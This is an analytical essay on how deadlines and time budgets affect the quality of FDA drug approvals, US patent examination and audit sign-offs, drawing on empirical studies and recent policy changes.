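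Drugs approved near the deadline could have more safety warnings even if nobody hurried. Priority drugs, for example, treat more serious conditions, so doctors can accept a greater inherent risk, as reported by RAPS, a trade body for regulatory specialists. If the FDA also approves more of these drugs close to the deadline, the near-deadline group will have more warnings. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for priority status and disease, so this example alone doesn't refute their result. But they could not control for how doubtful each drug looked to its reviewers, and close calls tend to come near the end of a review even without a deadline.

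The comparison group combines drugs that the FDA approved early with drugs that it approved after the deadline, which makes it harder to tell whether haste or the difficulty of the application explains the later safety problems. If difficulty is the cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it, whereas if haste is the cause, they should have fewer.

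Some of the same FDA authors later used the agency's internal database for a new analysis, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). It followed 219 drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 onward. By mid-2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had gained new boxed warnings. The timing of the review made no detectable difference to these outcomes. Drugs with priority status had about 3.5 times the risk of a new boxed warning, and having a boxed warning from the start also made a detectable difference.

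They concluded that reviewers may be unable to detect these problems from the evidence available before approval. If so, an extra month of reading would not have prevented them, and the argument against deadlines fails because it assumes that less examination leads to worse decisions. But with only 41 events, a modest effect of deadlines could easily go undetected.

By contrast, an analysis in *JAMA*, summarised in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, found that products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as others, with a 95 percent range of 1.19 to 3.05. It followed 222 new drugs and biological products for a median of almost 12 years and counted 123 safety events, including official safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. But products reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many events as the rest, which fits the idea that reviewers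 finish easy cases early.

The most reassuring evidence for the FDA is *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, which compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. However, such a comparison could miss a large increase in risk among near-deadline drugs, which were 28 percent of the total in the corrected 2008 figures. If haste raised their risk of a warning from 5 to 15 percent and did not affect other drugs, the overall rate would rise only from 5 to about 8 percent. Monitoring and staffing were also changing over the same years.

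Drugs approved just before a deadline probably have more safety problems later, since a separate group of researchers reported the same pattern in *JAMA*. Researchers have not settled how much of the excess comes from haste and how much from the kind of drug still pending near the deadline.

### The missing refusals

Neither side's data include drugs that the FDA refused. Carpenter and colleagues explain in a footnote that the agency does not consistently release data on refusals. They add that a refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk for the FDA's reputation.

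That footnote matters for the claim that hurried reviewers approve too many drugs. The FDA can meet its goal by either refusing or approving a drug, so refusals may bunch before the date as well. Suppose the agency decides 40 applications in an ordinary month and approves 30, and in a deadline month decides 200 and approves 100. Approvals have more than tripled, but the approval rate has fallen from 75 to 50 percent. A researcher who looked only at approvals would see them bunch before the deadline and might wrongly conclude that it pushed reviewers toward saying yes.

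So the user-fee studies leave the third premise, that less evidence leads to more approvals, untested.

### December, month-ends and holidays

Studying periods of haste unrelated to how long a drug has been under review can avoid the problem of close calls. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined the time of year when drugs were approved. A drug's formal deadline depends on the day its maker filed, so it can fall in any month. If reviewers also like to finish pending work before a break, approvals should rise at the end of the year whatever the filing date.

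Researchers collected 3,312 drug approvals from the United States and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals were also more common in the last ten or eleven days of the month in all the places studied. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

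That holiday pattern is hard to explain unless reviewers' behavior contributed to it. The American data use dates from the FDA, but the December figure for other countries calls for more caution because it uses the date a database first listed a drug as registered or launched, and companies have their own reasons for launching at a particular time.

Cohen and colleagues then compared reports of adverse effects among drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports than those approved in other months, in both the United States and the European Union, though the American estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Drugs approved at the end of a month in the United States showed a similar excess. American reports per December drug were also about 10 percent higher for each nine-percentage-point increase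 in December's share of the year's approvals.

Several checks count against the idea that December drugs were simply riskier to begin with:

- They were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and they had not been under review for longer than other drugs.
- The American result held after the team allowed for how widely patients used each drug.
- Drugs whose formal due date fell in December had no more adverse effects than others, so companies do not seem to time their weakest applications for a busy month.

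Because of these checks, this is better evidence that haste itself does harm than anything from the user-fee deadlines. But doctors, patients and companies file adverse-effect reports on suspicion, so a report does not establish that the drug was to blame. The haste here also comes from habit, since no agency in the sample had a formal quota for the year, as far as the team knew, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September.

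Refusals are missing from these data too, so they may have surged along with approvals. Cohen and colleagues still suggest reasons a rushed regulator would lean toward approval. Newspapers and politicians judge agencies by how many drugs they approve. The company, and perhaps patients, will protest a refusal immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The FDA also approves about 60 percent of new drug applications, which could make approval the normal answer.

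The last of these reasons has only a small effect in the drift-diffusion model. If 60 percent of files deserve approval, and false approvals and false rejections count equally, cutting the review from four hours to 15 minutes raises approvals from 60 percent to about 68 percent. A modest extra fear of false approvals would cancel this increase. Any strong lean toward approval at the FDA would have to come from the outside pressures.

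Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the harm. An average of 77 drugs won approval each December in the United States and the European Union, and a comparable drug had about 1,200 adverse-effect reports. A 20 percent excess would therefore add roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure as high as 9,000. The estimate is more useful as an indication of scale than as a count, because it treats every excess report of a death as a death caused by rushed review. It also assumes that, without the rush, regulators would have approved the same drugs with safer labels and doses. It does not subtract the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether rushed approvals do more harm than good.

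### Reviewing rushed approvals again

Even a regulator that is too cautious overall has no reason to relax its standards only in the week before Thanksgiving. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose two remedies. The first is a cap that would stop an agency from approving more than twice as many drugs in a month as its average over the previous 11. By their figures, the cap would do little in America, where December approvals run at about 1.95 times the average of the other months. It would restrict approvals more in the other countries, where the multiple is nearly three. But an agency that reached the cap would have to hold back drugs that its reviewers had properly finished assessing.

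Their second idea is a "holding tank". Drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would wait for one more evaluation after the rush, say in early January, before going on sale. This looks more promising to me than the cap because it aims extra work at the decisions most likely to need it.

Nobody has yet tried the second look, which would delay each drug by a few weeks. It would work only if the people doing it had the time and the authority to reverse a colleague's approval.

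### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which aimed to decide selected applications in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, describes how the program worked. A product qualified by serving one of five national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. FDA staff could start on parts of an application before the rest arrived, so they had those parts for longer than the target implies. They wrote a recommendation, and a council of senior officials discussed it before the relevant FDA centre decided. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

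Critics doubted that reviews could stay as thorough. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told the Associated Press that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in that time. The same story, published in The Independent as *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, reports that some staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill heard they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost an insult to the agency's reviewers, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

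The FDA did exceed the limit in some cases. It delayed two reviews partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death. It spent four months reviewing bitopertin, a rare-disease drug from Disc Medicine, and then rejected it. BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers* reports that the review team had asked for more time.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers. It had approved 12 of the drugs and refused one, bitopertin, while nine were still in the program. Twelve approvals in 13 decisions is far above the usual 60 percent, but the agency chose these products, and some were familiar. The first approval, which Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity* dates to December 9, 2025, went to Augmentin XR, an antibiotic the FDA had first approved in 2002. Another went to a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy.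 The nine undecided drugs may also include the doubtful ones, and the approval rate would fall if the FDA refused them.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program, though the health department says it is continuing. The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, and career scientists again control the timetable for the remaining nine drugs. It is too early to judge the safety of the 12 drugs the agency approved. In the *JAMA* study, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. For Augmentin XR, that would be early 2030.

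## Patent examiners given less time per application

The studies of FDA deadlines had no data on refused drugs or on the hours that reviewers spent. The US patent office publishes refusals as well as grants, and it allots a set amount of time to each application. It also cuts that time several times in an examiner's career. Two law professors, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, used these cuts to study how the same examiner decides with less time.

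### Why an examiner without an argument must grant

American law presumes that an application meets the conditions for a patent, so if the examiner can't find and explain a ground for rejection in the time she has, she must grant the patent.

Some grounds for rejection take much longer to prove than others. An examiner can reject an unclear application from its text alone. To show that an invention isn't new, she needs one earlier document that already describes it. Showing that it is obvious takes the most work. If somebody claims a folding ladder with a built-in lamp, the examiner might find the ladder in one old patent and the lamp in another, and would then have to explain why an ordinary engineer would have combined them.

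An examiner has 19 or 20 hours on average to read an application, search for prior art, write up decisions and answer the applicant's arguments. Frakes and Wasserman predicted that examiners with less time would grant more patents, search less and make fewer obviousness rejections. The model of a reviewer who leans toward the usual answer when evidence is short also predicts more grants, since granting was the usual answer in Frakes and Wasserman's data, at 68 percent of applications.

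### The same examiner with fewer hours

Each promotion between federal pay grades GS-7 and GS-14 cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the patent office finished between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner only with herself at other grades, so examiners who were always generous could not distort the result.

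A newly promoted examiner should also receive much the same kinds of inventions as before, because supervisors assign applications within a small technical group at random or for reasons unrelated to merit, such as who has a short queue. Consistent with this, promotion made little difference to the share of an examiner's applications that came from large companies, or to the share that inventors had already filed in Europe or Japan.

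The hours are for compound tools, one of the simplest technologies. The other columns cover all technologies and give the change from GS-7 in percentage points.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Grant rate | Grant rate, allowing for years of experience | Share of patents that Europe and Japan both granted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −2.4 |
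| GS-11 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −7.0 |

As the hours allotted per application fell by almost half, the same examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how much of the rise is attributed to experience. Grant rates rose in all 37 technical fields, although in a few they fell at first.

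The evidence that examiners looked at less is weaker. Obviousness made up about 45 percent of the grounds for rejection, and that share fell by five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners, rather than applicants, supplied 55 percent of the earlier documents cited in granted patents, and that share fell by two to five percentage points. The second measure is crude because it leaves out refused applications, and because an applicant who lists more documents lowers the examiner's share even if the examiner searches just as hard. Both shares fell, as Frakes and Wasserman predicted, but the changes are much smaller than the rise in grants.

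### Whether the extra patents were worse

Frakes and Wasserman compared American patent grants with decisions in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply broadly similar standards but spend more on each application. Among American patents whose owners had also applied in both Europe and Japan, 44 percent had been granted in both. That share fell by seven percentage points as the American examiner's pay grade rose from GS-7 to GS-14.

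The seven-point fall is an average over all the patents an examiner grants, including those she would have granted with more time, so the success rate of the extra patents must be lower by considerably more than seven points. Suppose that at GS-7 she grants 60 of every 100 applications, and half of those patents, 30, also succeed in Europe and Japan. At GS-14 she grants 70, and 43 percent of them succeed abroad, which is again 30. The ten extra patents therefore add no inventions that pass all three offices. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be as small as three points, in which case about three of the ten would succeed abroad, still well below the half that succeed at GS-7.

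This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that the extra approvals are worse than average. It doesn't establish that most of them were false approvals. In the same example, half the patents fail abroad even when the examiner has the most time, and an applicant may drop a foreign application just because the market is too small.

Frakes and Wasserman also assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. The extra patents did badly in Europe and Japan, which supports this assumption. If new examiners at GS-7 refused too much, some of the patents granted later would be for sound inventions that a beginner would have refused, and those should have done well abroad.

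Some defenders of patent owners reject this approach. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) complained that a "bad patents" premise ran through the professors' work and had done great damage to the patent system. That is a fair warning against calling every extra patent invalid, but it doesn't explain why the same examiner grants more patents after a promotion.

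A hurried examiner can also do harm by granting a patent that covers too much. Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, measured breadth by the length of the shortest independent claim, since each added phrase usually narrows what the patent covers. Examination added 44 words to that claim on average. Patents that took three examiner decisions gained about 30 more words than those that took one. Broad applications need more rounds anyway, so the extra rounds may not have caused all of the narrowing. Studies that count only grants and refusals don't measure this narrowing.

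### Experience, pay and supervision

Promotion changes more than the time examiners get per application, but neither experience nor pay explains the extra grants. If examiners grew more lenient with experience, their grant rates would climb steadily between promotions. The rates jump at each promotion and later drift down. By her ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate is more than five percentage points lower than when she reached that grade. Examiners also get regular raises within a grade without any change in their time per application, and grant rates don't climb with those raises.

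Looser supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. A junior examiner needs a senior colleague's signature on her work. She gains the right to sign some decisions herself partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. Examiners may grant more patents at these stages because nobody is checking their decisions.

The promotions to GS-12 and GS-13 help separate the effect of less time from that of less supervision, because they cut hours without giving any signing authority. Among examiners whom Frakes and Wasserman could follow from GS-11 to GS-14, the grant rate was 3.1 percentage points higher at GS-12 than at GS-11, and 6.2 points higher at GS-13. Supervisors may still have informally checked work less closely after these promotions. Frakes and Wasserman reply that a careless examiner would have no special reason to neglect obviousness, but this isn't very convincing, since a careless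 examiner might well skip the hardest work first. Their better reply is that grant rates fall again after each jump. Supervision would produce that pattern only if supervisors became less strict as soon as examiners were promoted and then slowly became stricter again.

Senior examiners may also have learned a quicker way to reach a good result. Wilson-deGrazia and two co-authors studied examiner's amendments, in which the examiner proposes wording that would make the application acceptable and the applicant agrees to it. They found that learning to use these amendments explained most of the increase in first-review approvals with seniority, without a loss of quality, so some of what looks like rubber-stamping is skill. But they still found a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at GS-14, and they explained approvals at the first review, whereas Frakes and Wasserman measured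 the final outcome.

The evidence is also firmer for the upper grades. Only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so at that level it is hard to separate the effect of a promotion from the effect of learning the job in the first year.

### Drug patents and two extra hours

A promotion changes an examiner's pay and supervision whatever she is examining, but losing time should do the most harm on applications that need the most time. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) used drug patents to separate the effect of lost time from the other effects of promotion. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first, then adds secondary patents on features such as the dose or whether the drug comes as a capsule or a cream. An active ingredient has a definite chemical structure that an examiner can look up, but judging whether a new dose was obvious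 takes longer.

Shortly after an examiner was promoted, the share of her secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such drop for her patents on active ingredients. The drop was larger when she probably couldn't see the European office's search report, which would have saved her some work.

Another test, which didn't involve promotions, used a February 2010 change that gave every patent examiner two more hours per application. The signs of validity in secondary drug patents improved. Pay, seniority or supervision can't easily explain this, but because the change applied to all examiners at once, there was no unaffected group for comparison.

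Ten points is a surprisingly large effect for one promotion, since European success fell by only 6.3 points over all the promotions from GS-7 to GS-14 in the 2017 study. Secondary drug patents may be unusually sensitive to examination time, or the estimate may be too high. Still, the contrast between secondary and active-ingredient patents is the best evidence that lost time, rather than something else about promotion, lowers the quality of the patents examiners grant.

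### A two-week deadline that produced refusals

The office also checks every two weeks whether examiners have met their output quota, and evidence from these deadlines suggests that a shortage of time does not always favour approval. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) reports that examiners finished a disproportionate number of first reviews on the last day and approved a far smaller share of those applications than of others. The gap was some 60 to 100 percent of the average approval rate at that stage.

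This is probably because a first rejection is provisional. The examiner gets credit for it immediately and can examine the application properly when the applicant replies, but she can't take back a grant. Frakes and Wasserman call these hasty refusals "shotgun" rejections. Examiners usually reached the right decision later, so the main harm was a wasted round of correspondence. Examiners may also have left borderline applications to the end of the fortnight and rejected them to get more time.

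In 2011 the office added bonuses based on how many days each review took. The share of first reviews finished on the last day fell by about half, and the difference in approvals disappeared. A comparison with European decisions showed no loss of accuracy.

In the same office, giving examiners less time per application raised the final grant rate, while a fortnightly deadline raised first-round refusals. In both cases examiners chose the answer that took less work at that point, which for a final decision is usually a grant.

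### Whether longer examination pays for itself

Even if more time would prevent bad patents, it might cost more than it saves. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office is "rationally ignorant" because few patents ever matter commercially, and it is cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for the office to examine every application closely.

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, put new estimates into Lemley's comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives their figures. Doubling examination time would cost about $660 million a year and lead to roughly 80,000 fewer patents. The savings come from three places:

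- About 2,400 fewer patent lawsuits a year (counting each patent in a suit separately) would save more than $490 million.
- About 270 fewer trials at the patent office's appeal board would save more than $110 million.
- Applicants would save around $300 million on lawyers, because each application would need about half a round less of correspondence.

The first two add up to roughly $600 million, which is less than the cost, so the conclusion depends on the third. Jotwell's reviewer doubted whether more examination time would shorten the correspondence and asked whether the office could find enough new examiners of similar quality.

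The cost is uncertain too. The $660 million figure is based on an examiner costing 2.04 times her salary once benefits, office space and management are included. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, also tried multiples of 1.5 and 2.5. Scaled in proportion, the cost would be about $490 million or $810 million. The total savings exceed even the higher figure, but only if the savings on correspondence are real.

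These sums leave out what bad patents cost everyone else, such as customers who pay monopoly prices. In the drug study, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50 percent more time for one year's secondary patents would bring cheaper generic drugs to market sooner, by a combined 16.9 years across all affected drugs. That benefit would far exceed the cost of the extra examiner time. But drug companies would earn less from each new drug and might develop fewer, and the estimate of net benefit doesn't establish the size of that loss.

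The law blog Written Description (2014) pointed out that replacing slow legal tests with clearer, quicker rules is an alternative to giving examiners more time. In addition to more time for examiners, *Decreasing the Patent Office's incentives to grant invalid patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) proposed limits on repeat applications and a fee schedule that gives the office less reason to grant patents.

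Lemley's argument depends on wrongly granted patents being corrected later, and one way of correcting them has become less available. The appeal board agreed to hear about 65 percent of challenges in October 2024 but only 37 percent in February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). With fewer trials, longer examination would save less money on trials, and more wrongly granted patents will survive unless somebody pays for a lawsuit.

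### Time pressure in the 2025 audit

Examiners still say that they are short of time. For its 2025 audit, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. In most of the groups, examiners said that they often didn't complete a thorough search. In all six, they described working unpaid hours to meet their goals. GAO didn't measure how common unpaid work is, but it affects how to read the promotion studies. If examiners offset part of a cut by working unpaid, they lose fewer hours than the official budget suggests, and each hour they do lose does more damage than the budget figures imply.

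Some applicants seem to take advantage of examiners' lack of time. Examiners told GAO that applicants completely rewrite their claims after the first rejection, knowing that examiners get much less credit for the second review. One examiner had four hours for the second review.

The office responds that extra time brings diminishing returns. It did add about 9 percent to the average time budget in 2019, and it reports that the number of decisions breaking the legal requirements then fell by 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023. This drop would support longer review if the added time caused it, but the office never tested that. The figures are also counts of errors rather than rates, so checking fewer decisions would lower them too.

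GAO concluded that supervisors' reviews probably overstate the quality of examiners' work. Under the error formula, an examiner can fail every check and still pass. Supervisors may also leave out errors they have found, and five errors in one decision count as one. In fiscal year 2023, 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality. Examiners get bonuses for output and timeliness but none for quality. An examiner therefore risks little by cutting a search short but can lose her job for missing her output goal.

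### Higher targets since October 2025

*The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025) sets out the higher output goals that took effect at the start of fiscal year 2026. An examiner now has to produce 100 percent of her assigned output for a satisfactory rating, up from 95 percent. An examiner who had just met the old standard must finish each application in 5 percent less time, which takes back about half of the time the office added in 2019. The office also raised the assigned output of examiners at GS-15. For GS-15 examiners who had just met the old standard, the two changes together cut the time per application by about 12 percent, roughly as much as a promotion does.

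Examiners also lost some smaller time allowances. They used to get an extra hour for each interview with an applicant, but now get only one such hour per application or renewed examination unless a supervisor approves more. Based on conversations with examiners, Patently-O (2025) expected fewer long discussions with applicants as a result. Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* that some examiners predicted patent quality would slip.

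But the office increased its checks at the same time. Supervisors must now review in depth at least four decisions per examiner each quarter, up from two. They must also look over every first decision by an examiner with signing authority before the office mails it. Quality now counts for 40 percent of an examiner's rating, up from 30, although the weight given to output rose by the same amount. The new checks could offset the lost time if supervisors have enough hours to do them properly.

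The effect on grants would be hard to see even without these checks. In the 2017 study, each promotion raised the grant rate by about two to three percentage points on average. A 5 percent cut in time is about half the cut that comes with a promotion, so it might raise the grant rate by one point, and only among examiners who had been working close to the minimum.

Recent approval figures are too noisy to show such a small change. Crouch (2026), in *The Real-Time View*, counted applications in the month they ended and found that the share becoming patents had dipped to 75 percent. Time pressure should raise this share, but many of those applications ended months after the examiner's decision. An applicant has three months to pay for an approved patent and up to six to answer a final rejection. A final rejection in October 2025 might therefore not appear as an abandoned application until April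 2026. The USPTO has also acknowledged delays in mailing notices of approval, which would temporarily lower the rate.

Dating each case by the examiner's last decision removes most of this lag. Crouch's *The Third Way* dates cases this way, but its data end in June 2025, before the new goals began.

None of these figures measures whether the decisions were right. Supervisors' error counts won't show that either, because the office changed the reviews and the goals together. A better test would compare GS-15 examiners with those at GS-14 before and after October 2025. Both groups face the new checks and the 100 percent standard, but only GS-15 examiners had their goals raised further. If the GS-15 grant rate rises faster, lost time is the likely reason. European and Japanese decisions on the same inventions could then show whether the extra patents were worse, though those decisions will take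 several years.

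## Auditors who sign off before the work is done

Researchers inferred from grants and citations that hurried patent examiners were cutting their searches short, but in auditing they have asked the reviewers directly. A company's auditor checks its annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The audit firm breaks the work into steps, such as writing to a sample of customers to confirm what they owe, and a team member signs off each step as complete. Premature sign-off means signing off a step before doing all the work it requires.

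Each signature covers only one step of the audit, but the partner who signs the final opinion relies on those signatures. If an auditor signed off on confirming invoices with customers but nobody wrote to them, the partner may approve accounts that include invoices nobody will pay.

### How often auditors admit it

Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed 409 auditors at the eight largest accounting firms. About 85 percent said they never, very rarely or rarely signed off early. According to Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002), in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, about 58 percent of Raghunathan's auditors had done it at some point in their careers. Together the figures imply that about 42 percent never had, 43 percent had done it rarely or very rarely, and 15 percent did it more often.

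Auditors most often signed off early because they thought the step was inessential or because time was short. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do so, and they mostly cited low risk. If they judged the risk correctly, signing early broke the rules but didn't weaken the audit, because the missing work would have changed nothing. However, auditors who skip a step don't find out whether they were right to skip it.

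Auditors have a reason to under-report early sign-offs, which could get them fired. Reckers and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparative Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs*, questioned some auditors directly and others by a method that hides each person's answer. In a simple version, each auditor privately tosses a coin. On heads she answers whether she signed off early in the past year, and on tails whether her mother was born between January and June, so nobody else knows which question she answered. Suppose 64 percent of all the auditors say yes. About half of those who got tails should say yes, which accounts for 25 of the 64 percentage points. The other 39 points come from the half who got heads, so an estimated 78 percent of that group (39 out of 50) said they had signed off early.

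Using a hidden-answer method, Reckers and colleagues estimated that over 78 percent of auditors had signed off early at least once in a year, with an average of almost ten early sign-offs. Auditors who answered directly reported significantly fewer. The 78 percent figure is rough because the method adds random noise and, by Arnold and colleagues' count, the study had only 119 participants. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the rise from 58 to 78 percent may mean the problem was getting worse. The change of method could explain the rise just as well, and so could the sample, which was all seniors, the group Raghunathan had found most likely to sign off early.

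McNair's 1991 survey of 150 junior auditors, summarised by Arnold and colleagues, also asked about other shortcuts. About 21 percent admitted to premature sign-off and 35 percent to superficial reviews, both of which could lead to dismissal. But 60 percent said they had accepted a weak explanation from a client, which usually led only to a talking-to. Auditors may avoid the acts that their firms punish most, or they may just avoid admitting to them. Accepting a weak explanation can let an error through as easily as skipping a step, so the rate of premature sign-off alone understates the amount of perfunctory work.

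*The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) surveyed 145 auditors at Britain's four largest firms. The auditors rated statements about auditors in general from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). They didn't have to admit to doing these things themselves, but their answers can't show how many of them sign off early. On average, they disagreed that auditors record checks they never carried out, whether to fit a tight budget (3.89) or to meet a deadline (3.97). Their answers were close to neutral on average about whether auditors sign off early under a tight budget (3.17) or when hurrying to meet a deadline (2.98).

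Trainees were more confident than experienced auditors that nobody fakes a check to fit a budget, with an average of 4.19 against 3.72. Experienced auditors review the trainees' work, so they may have caught some of them faking checks. Trainees also have more reason to deny that it happens, because they do most of the work that could be faked.

### Unpaid hours and skipped work

Among the British survey's statements about what auditors do, respondents agreed most strongly that auditors meet tight time budgets by working in their own time without recording it (2.01). An auditor with a budget of 40 hours for work that takes 50 can do the other ten at home and leave them off her timesheet. Hiding those hours doesn't help her meet a deadline, because she still has to find time to work them before the date.

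Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, tested tight time budgets and tight deadlines separately. They gave 135 American auditors one of four versions of a case about a small software company. In some versions, the time budget was about 20 percent below the previous year's. In others, the client moved the deadline earlier, which cut the available time by about 20 percent. The participants then estimated the chance that a junior auditor on the job would take each shortcut at least once.

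| Expected behaviour of the junior auditor | Neither cut | Budget cut | Deadline cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs off a step early | 26% | 31% | 39% | 42% |
| Reviews documents superficially | 27% | 41% | 47% | 61% |
| Accepts a weak explanation | 39% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Under-reports hours | 34% | 40% | 32% | 51% |

Only the tighter deadline significantly raised the expected chance of premature sign-off, and only the tighter budget significantly raised the expected chance of under-reported hours. Both raised the expected chance of superficial review. These results are based on guesses about an invented colleague rather than observed behavior. They fit the idea that auditors respond to a tight budget partly by working unpaid, and to a tight deadline more by cutting back on the work.

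*Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, a study of 494 managers and seniors by Bernardi and Arnold, found that auditors with a history of budget problems were more likely to hide hours but no more likely to sign off early. Hiding hours protects the current audit but harms later ones, because planners use recorded hours to set future budgets. If 50 hours of work are recorded as 40, next year's auditor will probably get 40 as well.

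Tight budgets also seem to make colleagues more forgiving. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) reviews research in which supervisors were less likely to report a false sign-off when the auditor responsible had been under heavy budget pressure. When supervisors did report one, the firm was less likely to take formal action.

### Shorter deadlines for annual reports

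Surveys can't establish whether shorter limits make the accounts worse, but a change in American rules gave researchers a chance to find out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, used to give every listed company 90 days after its financial year ended to file an annual report with audited accounts. It then shortened the deadline in two steps, which Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) describe in *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness of 10-K filings?*

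| Value of shares held by outside investors | Before December 2003 | From December 2003 | From December 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| $75 million to $700 million | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days |
| Over $700 million | 90 days | 75 days | 60 days |

A company that needs more time can get 15 extra days by notifying the SEC, but investors tend to treat the notice as bad news. A company that still doesn't file risks a trading suspension or removal from the stock exchange. Impink and colleagues found no sign that the shorter deadlines made late filing more common among companies that had previously filed on time. Unlike the patent office, these companies and their auditors mostly met the new deadlines, so they had to make up the lost time. They could do so without examining less, for instance by testing more of the accounts before the year ended.

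*Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared companies according to whether the rule had shortened their audits. An auditor who already finished in 60 days did not have to finish sooner when the limit fell from 90 days to 75. Earnings quality fell only where the time between the year's end and the audit report went down. The fall was larger among the smaller companies subject to the rule, and larger after the first cut than after the second.

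This is good evidence that the deadline itself lowered earnings quality. If some other change in those years had lowered it everywhere, it should also have fallen at the companies whose audits stayed the same length. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies with slow audits may have had more complicated accounts to begin with, and other new rules may have affected them more.

Earnings quality, or how faithfully a company's reported profit reflects its business, is also an indirect measure of audit quality. Reported profit depends heavily on estimates. For example, a company that sells $10 million of goods in December for payment in March has to estimate how much of that money it will never receive. Researchers usually can't check such an estimate, so they often use figures such as sales growth to predict what a company's accounting adjustments should be, and treat a large gap between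 the predicted and actual adjustments as a warning sign. But the gap may only mean that the company had an unusual year.

Even a real fall in earnings quality may not be the auditor's fault, because the shorter deadline also rushed the company's own accountants. Suppose they used to leave ten errors in the draft accounts and now leave 15, while the auditor still catches 80 percent. The published accounts then contain three errors instead of two, although the audit is just as good. Lambert and colleagues interpret their result as lower audit quality, and their survey of 32 retired audit partners gives this interpretation some support. The partners described difficulty getting and evaluating complex valuations, such as those for pensions, and settling corrections with the client.

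### Misstatements, investors and company size

Boland, Bronson and Hogan (2015), in *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality*, used a more direct measure, misstatements in published accounts. They counted each one in the year it began, since an error can go unnoticed for years. New misstatements became more likely among the mid-sized companies after the cut from 90 to 75 days, but not among the largest companies after that cut or the later one to 60 days.

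New misstatements among the mid-sized companies became less likely again after another rule required management and auditors to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent accounting errors. That rule took effect in November 2004, less than a year after the shorter deadline, so it is hard to tell whether auditors adapted to having 75 days or the extra checking made up for the lost time.

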